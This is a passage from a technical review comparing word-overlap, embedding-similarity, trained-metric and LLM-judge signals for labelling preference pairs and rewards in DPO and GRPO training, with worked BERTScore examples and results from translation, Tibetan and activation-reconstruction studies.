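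This is a concern for DPO, because on-policy pairs come from a single model. Overlap should work best early in post-training, when some responses don't address the prompt at all. Chang and colleagues give the example of the untrained Qwen model, which wrote about counting fruit in Python when asked for headlines about bio-energy. Overlap with almost any reference would reveal that mistake. Once every response is on topic and in the right format, the remaining differences are harder to detect from word overlap.

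The task also has to limit how much good answers can vary. Peer review of scientific papers doesn't, since two reviewers can make different but equally valid points. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, compared reviews by several models with human ones. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters got a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-5.2 (0.140 against 0.124), but a model that compares meanings scored GPT-5.2 much higher (0.95 against 0.79). The Qwen model also cited many papers that its searches had not found. Su and colleagues used overlap only as a secondary measure and left it out of their training reward.

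Word overlap can fail on short factual answers for the opposite reason, because a wrong answer may differ from the reference by one word. In the treaty example, the answer with the wrong year gets a BLEU score of 0.84. The correct answer "Paris, 1951" is a quarter as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty alone multiplies its score by 0.05. Adding references with other wordings might raise the correct answers' scores, but it wouldn't lower the wrong answer's score.

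## Does embedding similarity tell right answers from wrong ones?

Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms and barely penalizes a wrong year. Embedding similarity helps a lot with synonyms but much less with errors like a wrong year.

### From vectors to a score

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that an encoder computes for a text. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, describe the usual training method, which is contrastive: it moves the vectors of similar texts closer together and those of dissimilar texts further apart. The standard measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

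$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't matter. If the reference answer's vector is (1, 0), a response at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and a response at (3, 4) scores 3/5, or 0.6.

One vector has to represent a whole answer, so a single wrong word may barely move it. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compared texts token by token instead (a token is a word or part of a word). Their encoder gives each token a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence. Each token is matched with the most similar token in the other text. Averaging over the n tokens x_i of the reference answer gives recall, and averaging over the m tokens y_j of the response gives precision:

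$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in word-level F1.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris 1951" and an encoder assigns these made-up unit vectors: Paris (1, 0), 1951 (0, 1), 1957 (0.28, 0.96), capital (0.96, −0.28) and French (0.8, −0.6). In the response "French capital 1951", "French" matches "Paris" at 0.8, "capital" matches "Paris" at 0.96, and "1951" matches itself at 1, so precision, their average, is 0.92.

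| Response | Precision | Recall | BERTScore F1 | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris 1957" (wrong) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| "French capital 1951" (right) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The paraphrase now gets nearly full credit, but so does the wrong year, and the wrong answer still scores higher. BERTScore has an optional weighting that makes rare tokens count more, so a mistake in the year would lower the score more than a mistake in a common word. But the weight would apply only to the small gap between 0.96 and 1.

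BERTScore was still an improvement on earlier metrics. In an example from the BERTScore paper, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". On translations and image captions from 363 systems, BERTScore matched human judgments better than existing metrics did. In both tasks, wording varies a lot and most candidates at least attempt to express the same content.

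### Scores in a narrow range

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values occupy a much smaller range in practice, possibly because of how the encoder arranges its vectors. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore scored a million pairs of random sentences, took the average as a baseline b, and rescaled every score s:

$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Rescaling with b = 0.85 turns scores of 0.93 and 0.96 into 0.53 and 0.73. The gap is wider but the order is the same, and the rescaling was meant only to make scores easier to read. A developer who pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest gets the same pairs. GRPO isn't affected either, because it already standardises the scores within each group. Rescaling matters only if the developer adds the score to other rewards or compares it with a fixed cutoff.

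A threshold has more effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, gave no reward for similarity up to a threshold τ and rescaled the rest:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set τ to the minimum adequate level that the policy had reached after a short first round of fine-tuning. With τ = 0.6, for example, scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. This removes differences between poor responses, which is useful if those differences are mostly noise. In a preference pipeline, the two poor responses would tie, so they couldn't form a pair. But a threshold can't help when a wrong answer scores higher than a right one and both are above it.

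Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, used BERTScore as one of four GRPO rewards. They normalised each reward within its group of responses before adding them up, so that BERTScore's narrow range wouldn't make it count for less. But this normalisation can make a meaningless difference in the third decimal place count as much as a large one.

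### Numbers, negation and names

Opitz and Michail tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements, where it is clear which quantities are close. For example, a model should place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models ranked such comparisons correctly 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 75%. Size made little difference among Qwen3's embedding models, which scored between 68% and 70% at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

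The mistakes suggest that the models respond to how a number is written. The two models examined most closely placed 2.5 liters closer to 7.5 liters than to 3 liters, presumably because both strings end in ".5 liters". One of them also gave "nine liters" a low similarity to "9 liters". To check whether the embeddings contained the right information but weighted it poorly, Opitz and Michail fitted a regression that could reweight the embedding's dimensions. Accuracy on held-out measurements rose only from 67% to 68%.

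*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found even weaker results on numerical details within longer text. Thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored highest on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers, the format used for years.

Embedding similarity can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about funding for former Fulbright scholars that differ only in whether the money "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98, so the contradictory pair scores higher than the pair that agrees. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the model's own conclusion was correctly ranked most similar to the reference answer, but a negated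 copy of the reference came second.

If two responses differ only in one fact, the right one will usually score higher, because it is at least as close to the reference in everything else. If the wording differs too, the wrong one can score higher, because a wrong year or a "not" changes the score so little that an extra adverb can outweigh it. Responses sampled from one policy nearly always differ in wording, and they usually share a topic, which embeddings represent best.

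Part of the problem is how researchers have defined similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a common definition gives a score of 0 to texts on different topics, and so depends mainly on topic. By that standard, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are a close match. Encoders can learn a different standard. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) builds training examples from 50,000 sentences such as "I will go to school". Training pulls each sentence towards a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") and pushes it away from a negated one ("I will not go to school"). This addresses negation directly, but there's little reason to expect it to teach an encoder about dates or names.

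### Word overlap against embeddings

Wang and colleagues had a small model guess the prompt from a response, then directly compared several ways of measuring how well the guess matched the real prompt. The table shows how often selecting by each measure gave the best of four responses, averaged over four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time.

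| Measure of similarity | Best response found |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B asked for a similarity score | 31.8% |
| Cosine similarity of RoBERTa-large embeddings | 27.7% |

The simplest measure performed best, and whole-text embeddings barely beat chance. Wang and colleagues had expected embeddings to do better. From examples they read, they suspect that the prompt guessed from a flawed response is often related to the real prompt but different in scope. For example, a request for three causes of the French Revolution is close in meaning to a request for an overview focused on why it happened. BERTScore may therefore rate the match highly, while word-level F1 penalises the different words. Names are another problem, since "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings.

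The lead over BERTScore is too small to mean much. Results for a single model typically varied by about two points between runs, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. The last row may also understate how well embeddings can do, because RoBERTa-large was trained to predict missing words. An encoder trained to place similar sentences close together could do better.

More importantly, the experiment compared instructions, not answers. Instructions are short, and two versions of the same one tend to share their key nouns, which favors word overlap. A good long answer can differ from its reference in almost every sentence. So the result shows that a measure of meaning isn't automatically better than counting words, but not that word-level F1 would label answers better than BERTScore.

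### PrefBERT: an encoder trained on ratings

An encoder can also learn to predict quality directly. Li and colleagues, who also criticised ROUGE and BERTScore, trained PrefBERT, an encoder with 150 million parameters that reads the reference answer and the response together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 responses with quality ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings. They converted each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and minimised the squared error between PrefBERT's score and the converted rating.

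PrefBERT therefore has more in common with the trained encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* than with cosine similarity. It can learn which differences from the reference matter, whereas cosine similarity only measures how close two vectors are.

The team used PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model as GRPO rewards, so these results concern using the scores directly as rewards, not preference pairs. The prompts came from three sets of open-ended questions and instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated a sample of answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

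| Reward | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the model's answers lower after training with BERTScore. Human raters rated them slightly higher, but a gain of four points on a sample this small could easily be chance. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, GPT-4's ratings fell sharply after training with BERTScore. GPT-4 gave a 4 or 5 to 38.9% of that version's answers before training, 6.5% after training with BERTScore and 65.4% after training with PrefBERT.

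People also preferred PrefBERT's model, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper reports 51% overall but 60%, 55% and 55% on the three sets of prompts, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Formatting may explain some of this preference. The model used structured formatting such as headings and lists in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and raters often noted that this made answers easier to read.

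Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a training signal, because the rewards rose by only 0.05 and 0.25 during training. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO scales up small differences within a group. The reference answers were probably part of the problem. Many came from Reddit, and GPT-4 gave a 4 or 5 to only 14% of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers after ordinary fine-tuning on the references. Rewarding similarity to poor answers can't be expected to produce good ones. BLEU did much better as a reward in *BLEUBERI*, where the references were stronger.

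### Tibetan: where embedding similarity helped

Zhang, Liu and colleagues had more success when they trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They adapted an encoder that already covered Tibetan, using pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning. Before using its scores as a reward, they checked on a small set of sentence pairs that the scores were higher for pairs closer in meaning.

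The policy was first fine-tuned briefly on 5,000 examples so that it could at least write in the right script. It was then trained with GRPO, using the thresholded similarity as the main reward. On translation, BLEU rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and embedding similarity to the reference from 0.56 to 0.72. On headlines, ROUGE-L rose from 0.22 to 0.25 and similarity from 0.58 to 0.64. The gains in BLEU and ROUGE-L are better evidence of improvement than the gains in similarity, because neither metric was part of the reward.

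A multilingual encoder gives similar vectors to the same content in different languages, so the policy could score well on the similarity reward with a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese. To prevent this, the team added a second reward for staying in one script, which a simple program could check.

They also tried other combinations of rewards for translation:

| Rewards | Similarity to the reference |
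|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and script check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and script check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity, no script check | 0.23 |

The last row shows how much the script check mattered. The embedding reward's win over BLEU is less informative, because the test also measured embedding similarity, and a policy trained on that should score well.

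Comparing GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on all the training data gives more independent evidence. For translation, fine-tuning was clearly better, with a BLEU score of 0.60, and GPT-5.2 preferred its translations in 59% of comparisons, against 34% for GRPO. But fine-tuning also did more harm to the model's Chinese reading comprehension, with an average test score of 41.8, compared with 47.0 for GRPO. For headlines, GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO model's output by 51% to 35%, even though the fine-tuned model had a higher ROUGE-L. One article can have many good headlines, so a reward that tolerates different wording makes sense for this task. However, the two models also differed in training method, and the headline experiment had no GRPO run with another reward, so embedding similarity may not fully explain the GRPO model's advantage.

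This was a favourable case for embeddings. The policy could barely write Tibetan at first, so many of its mistakes were probably large enough for an encoder to detect, and the encoder had been adapted to the task.

Embedding similarity is less useful when a program can check the answer. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve grade-school mathematics problems by writing programs in the logic language Prolog. They compared three sets of rewards, all of which rewarded programs for producing the right number. The most accurate setup, at 89.9%, used the only set without a reward for embedding similarity to a reference program. The other two sets also added other rewards, so similarity may not be what lowered their accuracy.

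### Choosing which pairs to label

Embeddings can also help build preference pairs without being used to judge which response is better. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses them to choose which two responses a person should label. It compares the responses with each other, so it needs no reference answer.

They ran each response through the language model without its prompt and averaged the model's internal vectors over all tokens. They then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of responses to the same prompt. One option was to select the most similar pair, which should be hard to label, and another was to select the least similar pair, which should be easy. A third was to split the responses into two clusters and pair the responses nearest the two centres. Similarity between responses hardly changed during DPO, so they could select pairs once, before training.

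The first test used Reddit posts with three replies each and took the labels from users' votes. After DPO on each kind of pair, the team measured the implicit reward gap on test pairs, which shows how strongly the trained policy favours the reply with more votes. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 3.65 with the cluster pairs, 3.28 with the least similar pairs, 3.18 with random pairs and 2.85 with the most similar pairs. The order was the same for two smaller models.

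The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has only one pair per prompt. The team sorted the pairs by similarity and trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on the less similar half, a random half or the more similar half. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the model before DPO. On harmlessness, the trained model won 72% of comparisons with the less similar half, 67% with the random half and 66% with the more similar half. On helpfulness, the figures were 80%, 76% and 78%. These differences are weak evidence, because each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of more than four points. The paper reports a 90% margin of error of 0.0074, but its standard errors imply about 0.074.

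Cleaner labels could plausibly explain the advantage. When GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs of each kind, it agreed with the original labels more often on dissimilar pairs than on similar ones. Differences that embeddings miss do less harm here than when similarity picks the winner, because they can't reverse a label, but they can still affect which pairs get selected. Two answers that differ only in the year would have almost identical embeddings, so this method would tend to skip them, even though that pair would teach the policy about the year and nothing else.

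## What happens when different signals label the same outputs?

The experiments so far are hard to compare because they differ in models, prompts and reference answers as well as in signals. A cleaner test is to score the same responses with several signals, build pairs from each set of scores, and train the same model separately on each set. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with DPO, though on an unusual task.

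### AVPO: eight reconstructions, several signals

When a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, trains another model to reconstruct the text from the activation at the text's last token, so that people can read what the first model has represented. The texts were at most 64 tokens long and included news, encyclopedia articles, scientific writing and chatbot requests. A reconstruction of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards might omit details, saying only that an award ceremony took place, or invent them, such as a date and a host.

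For the comparison of signals, Qwen3-4B reconstructed texts from its own activations. After ordinary supervised training, it wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and the team scored them in four ways:

- **Gist:** Qwen3-32B answered a question about the overall meaning of the text, using only the reconstruction. The same model then compared the answer with the source text and graded it from 0 to 4.
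- **Detail:** The procedure was the same, but the question usually asked for something more specific.
- **Names and numbers:** A program computed F1 between the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts, so an invented name lowered the score as well as a missing one.
- **BERTScore:** This compared the reconstruction directly with the source text, without a question.

The highest-scoring reconstruction became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Very repetitive reconstructions could be rejected but not chosen. Pairs also needed a margin above 0.2, except with BERTScore. For BERTScore, the team kept the 18,295 pairs with the widest margins, to match the number of pairs for gist.

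Different signals often gave different pairs. On a shared set of 30,000 texts, the average of gist and detail gave the same pair as names and numbers in only 14.2% of the cases where both gave a usable pair, and the same pair as gist alone in 60.2%. By contrast, raising the weight of names and numbers in a mixed score from 20% to 30% left 97.8% of the pairs unchanged. A developer therefore has more to gain from comparing different signals than from adjusting the weights in a mixed score.

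The 14.2% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because both members of the pair had to match. Two signals that picked at random from eight candidates would agree on both only 1.8% of the time. Ties probably add to the disagreement, since the average of gist and detail has only nine possible values.

Zhao and colleagues then ran one round of DPO on each set of pairs and tested the models on 1,560 new texts. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1 except BERTScore, which they rescaled.

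| Source of the labels | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.424 |
| Gist | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.348 |
| Detail | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 | 0.364 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.247 | 0.332 | – | 0.423 |
| Mixture (35% gist, 35% detail, 30% names and numbers) | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | – |

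Gist labels gave the largest gains, even on detail questions. One possible reason is that a detail question often depends on a single fact, and if all eight reconstructions miss it, the signal can't distinguish between them.

Training on BERTScore labels barely changed the model's scores, even on BERTScore itself. The 0.007 drop in gist is probably noise, since the gain from the mixture varied by about 0.01 across five repeated runs. Labels based on names and numbers had little more effect. The model had already learned to reproduce the source's words during supervised training, so rewarding word matches may have added little.

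Although gist labels were the most useful in the experiment, they lowered BERTScore from 0.424 to 0.348, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have concluded that the labels had damaged the model.

### What the rejected responses added

To test whether training on good reconstructions alone explained the gains, Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to the chosen responses from the mixture, without the rejected ones. Gist rose from 0.254 to just 0.257, compared with 0.334 after DPO on the full pairs, so nearly all of the improvement in gist depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Pang and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind in mathematics.

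However, the control had the highest F1 on names and numbers, at 0.245, slightly above the 0.242 from DPO on pairs labelled by names and numbers.

### Two limits of the comparison

The signals were not fully separate, because every condition used the same filter. When both reconstructions in a pair had a score for names and numbers, the team kept the pair only if the chosen one scored at least as high as the rejected one. The "gist" row therefore shows the combined effect of gist labels and this filter. Without the filter, the signals might have disagreed more often.

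Despite the filter, gist labels lowered the score for names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. This may be because the judge was shown the answer to the question but not the reconstruction, so an invented name elsewhere in the text did not lower the gist score. Longer reconstructions are also more likely to contain something useful. In a related experiment, where Qwen3-4B reconstructed texts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one round of DPO on the mixture raised the average length from 29 to 41 words.

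Further rounds raised the average of gist and detail but made the side effects worse. In that experiment, the average rose from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four. The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 10.8% and then 36.6%, even though the pipeline never used such outputs as chosen responses.

The other limit is that Qwen3-32B produced both the gist and detail labels and the final scores for them. It also answered the questions, so the policy may have learned to write text that suited this model. On 2,000 answers, its grades correlated at about 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that the grades were not peculiar to Qwen3-32B, but the three judges could still make the same mistakes.

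A test on new kinds of text gives better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed texts from its own activations before and after four rounds of DPO on the mixture. GPT-4.1-mini graded most of the answers, and simple rules checked patients' names, ages and sexes.

| Information recovered | Before DPO | After DPO | With no text at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
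| Patient's main complaint | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Patient's age, within two years | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Patient's sex | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement in general meaning remained with a different judge, though Qwen3-32B still answered the questions. But the model lost specific facts. After training, its reconstructions were no more useful for identifying a patient's sex than no text.

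### BLEU or COMET for choosing translations

Translation offers more comparisons of this kind because researchers have developed many metrics for it. COMET is a family of encoders trained to predict human ratings of translations. The standard version scores a translation using the source sentence and a reference translation. Like PrefBERT, it learned from ratings which differences matter, so it can give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. Two related metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE, don't need a reference translation.

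Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, compared BLEU and COMET as ways of picking preference pairs. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate English news into six languages, one sentence at a time. The model wrote two translations of each sentence without context and two with the preceding text. BLEU or COMET then ranked the translations within each condition and across the two.

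The loss was contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which resembles DPO without the reference model and adds a term that makes the chosen response more probable. The table shows average COMET scores after training.

| Metric used to pick the pairs | Sentence alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 87.11 | 87.15 |
| BLEU | 86.96 | 87.16 |
| COMET, sentence by sentence | 87.97 | 88.03 |
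| COMET, average of sentence and document versions | 87.99 | 88.06 |

COMET labels raised the COMET score by nearly a point, while BLEU labels left it about the same. The comparison may favor COMET labels because they come from the same metric as the score.

Other checks suggest that the COMET labels did improve the translations. Average BLEU rose by 0.6 points without context and 0.9 with it, although BLEU wasn't used to create these labels. GPT-5 scored translations of 1,200 sentences on a 100-point scale, and the average rose from 85.7 to 87.7 without context and from 86.3 to 87.9 with it. Li and colleagues also asked people to score the translations in 200 of the English–Spanish training pairs without knowing which one COMET had chosen. They preferred the chosen translation in 112 pairs and the rejected one in 66, and scored the two equally in 22. Excluding ties, COMET's label matched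 the human choice 63% of the time.

The model trained on BLEU labels had no such checks, so the size of COMET's advantage is uncertain. The filters may also have favoured COMET. They kept only pairs in which both translations scored above 30 and the scores differed by 0.2 to 10 points. BLEU scores for single sentences are often below 30 or more than 10 points apart, so the same limits would have removed many of the pairs that BLEU separated most clearly. BLEU nearly matched a reward model in *BLEUBERI*, but the responses there came from different models and often differed much more than two translations of the same sentence do.

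### Why the labelling metric flatters the model

A metric's score combines real quality with error. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. Systematic errors, such as extra credit for a certain length or phrasing, favor the same traits in pair after pair, so the policy learns those traits along with real quality. If the same metric then evaluates the policy, both appear as improvement.

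A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each score s is the sum of quality q and an independent error e, both normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_e². If a pair has a score margin of Δs, the expected difference in quality is

$$E[\Delta q] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta s$$

When the two variances are equal, a margin of 0.4 corresponds to an average quality difference of 0.2. A second metric with unrelated errors would also show an average difference of 0.2. If its errors instead had the same variance as the first metric's errors and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would show an average difference of 0.3. Switching to a metric with correlated errors therefore removes only part of the exaggeration.

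In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in translation and called it metric interference. In one experiment, they used metrics to filter training data, not to label preference pairs. From a pool of 10 million translations, they took the 80,000 that each metric scored highest and fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2B on each set. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. Lower scores are better for MetricX, another metric trained on human ratings.

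| Metric that selected the data | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

On each metric, the model trained on data selected by that metric scored highest. Filtering beat random selection on all three metrics, so the improvement is probably real. But the table can't show which metric selects the best data, because a different model scores highest in each column.

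### The same effect with preference pairs

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, found a similar pattern with preference pairs and the CPO loss. In one comparison, each source sentence had only two candidate translations, one from the 13-billion-parameter policy and one from GPT-4. The pairs were labelled with either xCOMET-QE or chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts overlapping character sequences. Both signals labelled the same two texts, so they could differ only in which one they marked as chosen. The table shows results for translation out of English.

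| Source of the labels | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| xCOMET-QE | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| chrF | 90.8 | 79.4 | 51.1 |

Each set of labels again did best on its own metric. The chrF labels also lowered the other two scores below their starting values. The conflict was much milder for translation into English, where both sets of labels raised all three scores and had almost identical chrF results.

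Training on a metric's labels doesn't guarantee a better score on that metric. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added the human reference translation to the candidates, training on chrF labels lowered chrF from 49.5 to 42.5. The reference matches itself perfectly, so under chrF it was always the chosen response. With the same candidates, xCOMET-QE labels raised xCOMET-QE to 92.8 but lowered chrF to 47.7. When the team instead sampled all the candidates from the policy, xCOMET-QE rose almost as much and chrF fell only to 49.0.

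The effect also appears with standard DPO. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) first tested metrics against the ratings of professional linguists, who scored five translations of each of 200 sentences in two language pairs. The team chose the average of two xCOMET models as its signal because that average did best overall. The translation it ranked highest was among the linguists' favourites only 47% to 49% of the time. When good translations are this hard to tell apart, a metric's systematic errors can easily determine the label.

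The team then used this signal to label about 18,000 pairs and trained TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model, on them. For translation out of English, plain DPO raised xCOMET from 85.3 to 86.1 but lowered chrF from 52.3 to 49.9. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen responses raised xCOMET to 86.4 and kept chrF nearly unchanged at 52.4.

chrF, like BLEU, penalises good paraphrases as well as errors, so the lower chrF after plain DPO does not prove that the translations got worse. MetricX improved from 1.78 to 1.44, but this is weak reassurance because its training data is similar to xCOMET's.

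### Why a related metric is a poor check

Pombal and colleagues give an example from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. One system, Tower-v2, generated several translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose among them. It ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation. The automatic ranking used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi rather than the version of COMET used to choose the translations, but their errors were apparently similar enough to COMET's to distort the ranking.

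Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose among translations from Chinese to English, the average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Choosing with COMET instead raised the COMET score to 82.3 but the Prometheus score only to 3.58. These experiments only selected among the outputs of a model that was already trained. Pombal and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in training, where the metric influences the output less directly.

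Direct use of the score in GRPO produces a similar split. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate, using BLEU, CometKiwi or their sum as the reward. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.9 | 52.1 | 67.1 |
| BLEU | 33.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| CometKiwi | 24.3 | 69.8 | 76.9 |
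| BLEU plus CometKiwi | 36.3 | 65.1 | 72.1 |

With the BLEU reward, BLEU more than doubled while xCOMET fell slightly. xCOMET was not a reward in any run, but it is related to CometKiwi, so its high score for the CometKiwi run isn't fully independent evidence. The summed reward gave a higher BLEU score than the BLEU reward alone, which is another exception to the rule that a model does best on the metric it was trained with.

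Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET's scores. They modeled how COMET relates to several other metrics on translations that COMET did not help to choose, then used those metrics to predict the score COMET would normally give the system under test. On comparisons with strong systems, this raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX gave lower agreement than keeping COMET.

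A more practical check is to combine a very different metric with some human evaluation. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used GRPO with a reward that averaged CometKiwi and an embedding similarity between the source and the translation. Their main test metric was chrF++, a variant of chrF that has little in common with either part of the reward, and scores improved in all 13 languages. In a small human study of four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones. The team also treats COMET-22, the standard reference-based version, as fully independent of the reward, which is probably too generous given how closely COMET and CometKiwi are related.

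### Explanations: embeddings, ROUGE-L or a judge

*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose and explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. The model trained with a judge's scores did poorly when other judges compared the results, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators favour models trained on similar signals. The experiment used GRPO with the scores as direct rewards, not preference pairs.

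Each run rewarded the explanation in a different way. One used the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of an explanation written by a tutor. Explanations tend to have similar embeddings whatever their content, so the team subtracted the similarity to an average embedding from the dataset:

$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{response}}, v_{\text{tutor}}) - \cos(v_{\text{response}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

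The subtraction removes credit for sounding like a typical explanation, and the factor of 4 spreads the rewards over roughly 0 to 1. Other runs used ROUGE-L alone, a language model as judge, or embedding similarity combined with ROUGE-L. All runs also rewarded a correct final answer, the right format and some written reasoning.

Three language models then compared explanations from different versions of the model, with no labels showing which version wrote each one. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means a higher expected share of wins for the higher-rated side.

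| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 | 58.1% |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 | 58.0% |
| Judge | 1481 | 58.0% |
| Baseline model | 1467 | 46.5% |

The gap between embedding similarity and ROUGE-L corresponds to a win rate of about 57%, and the gap between embedding similarity and the judge to about 60%, both moderate differences. The signal for the explanation affected how much the judges liked the text, but accuracy was practically the same in all three runs, most likely because each gave the same reward for a correct answer.

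This result favours embeddings more than the PrefBERT experiments did, perhaps because tutors wrote the reference explanations, while many of the PrefBERT references came from Reddit.

Using the scores directly weakens the comparison. Pappone and colleagues added the rewards without weights, so a signal with widely spread scores had more influence than one with a narrow range. They had scaled the embedding reward to fill most of the range from 0 to 1, which may have given it an advantage over ROUGE-L. Labelling preference pairs with each explanation score alone would avoid this problem.

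## Once the outputs are scored, which two should form the pair?

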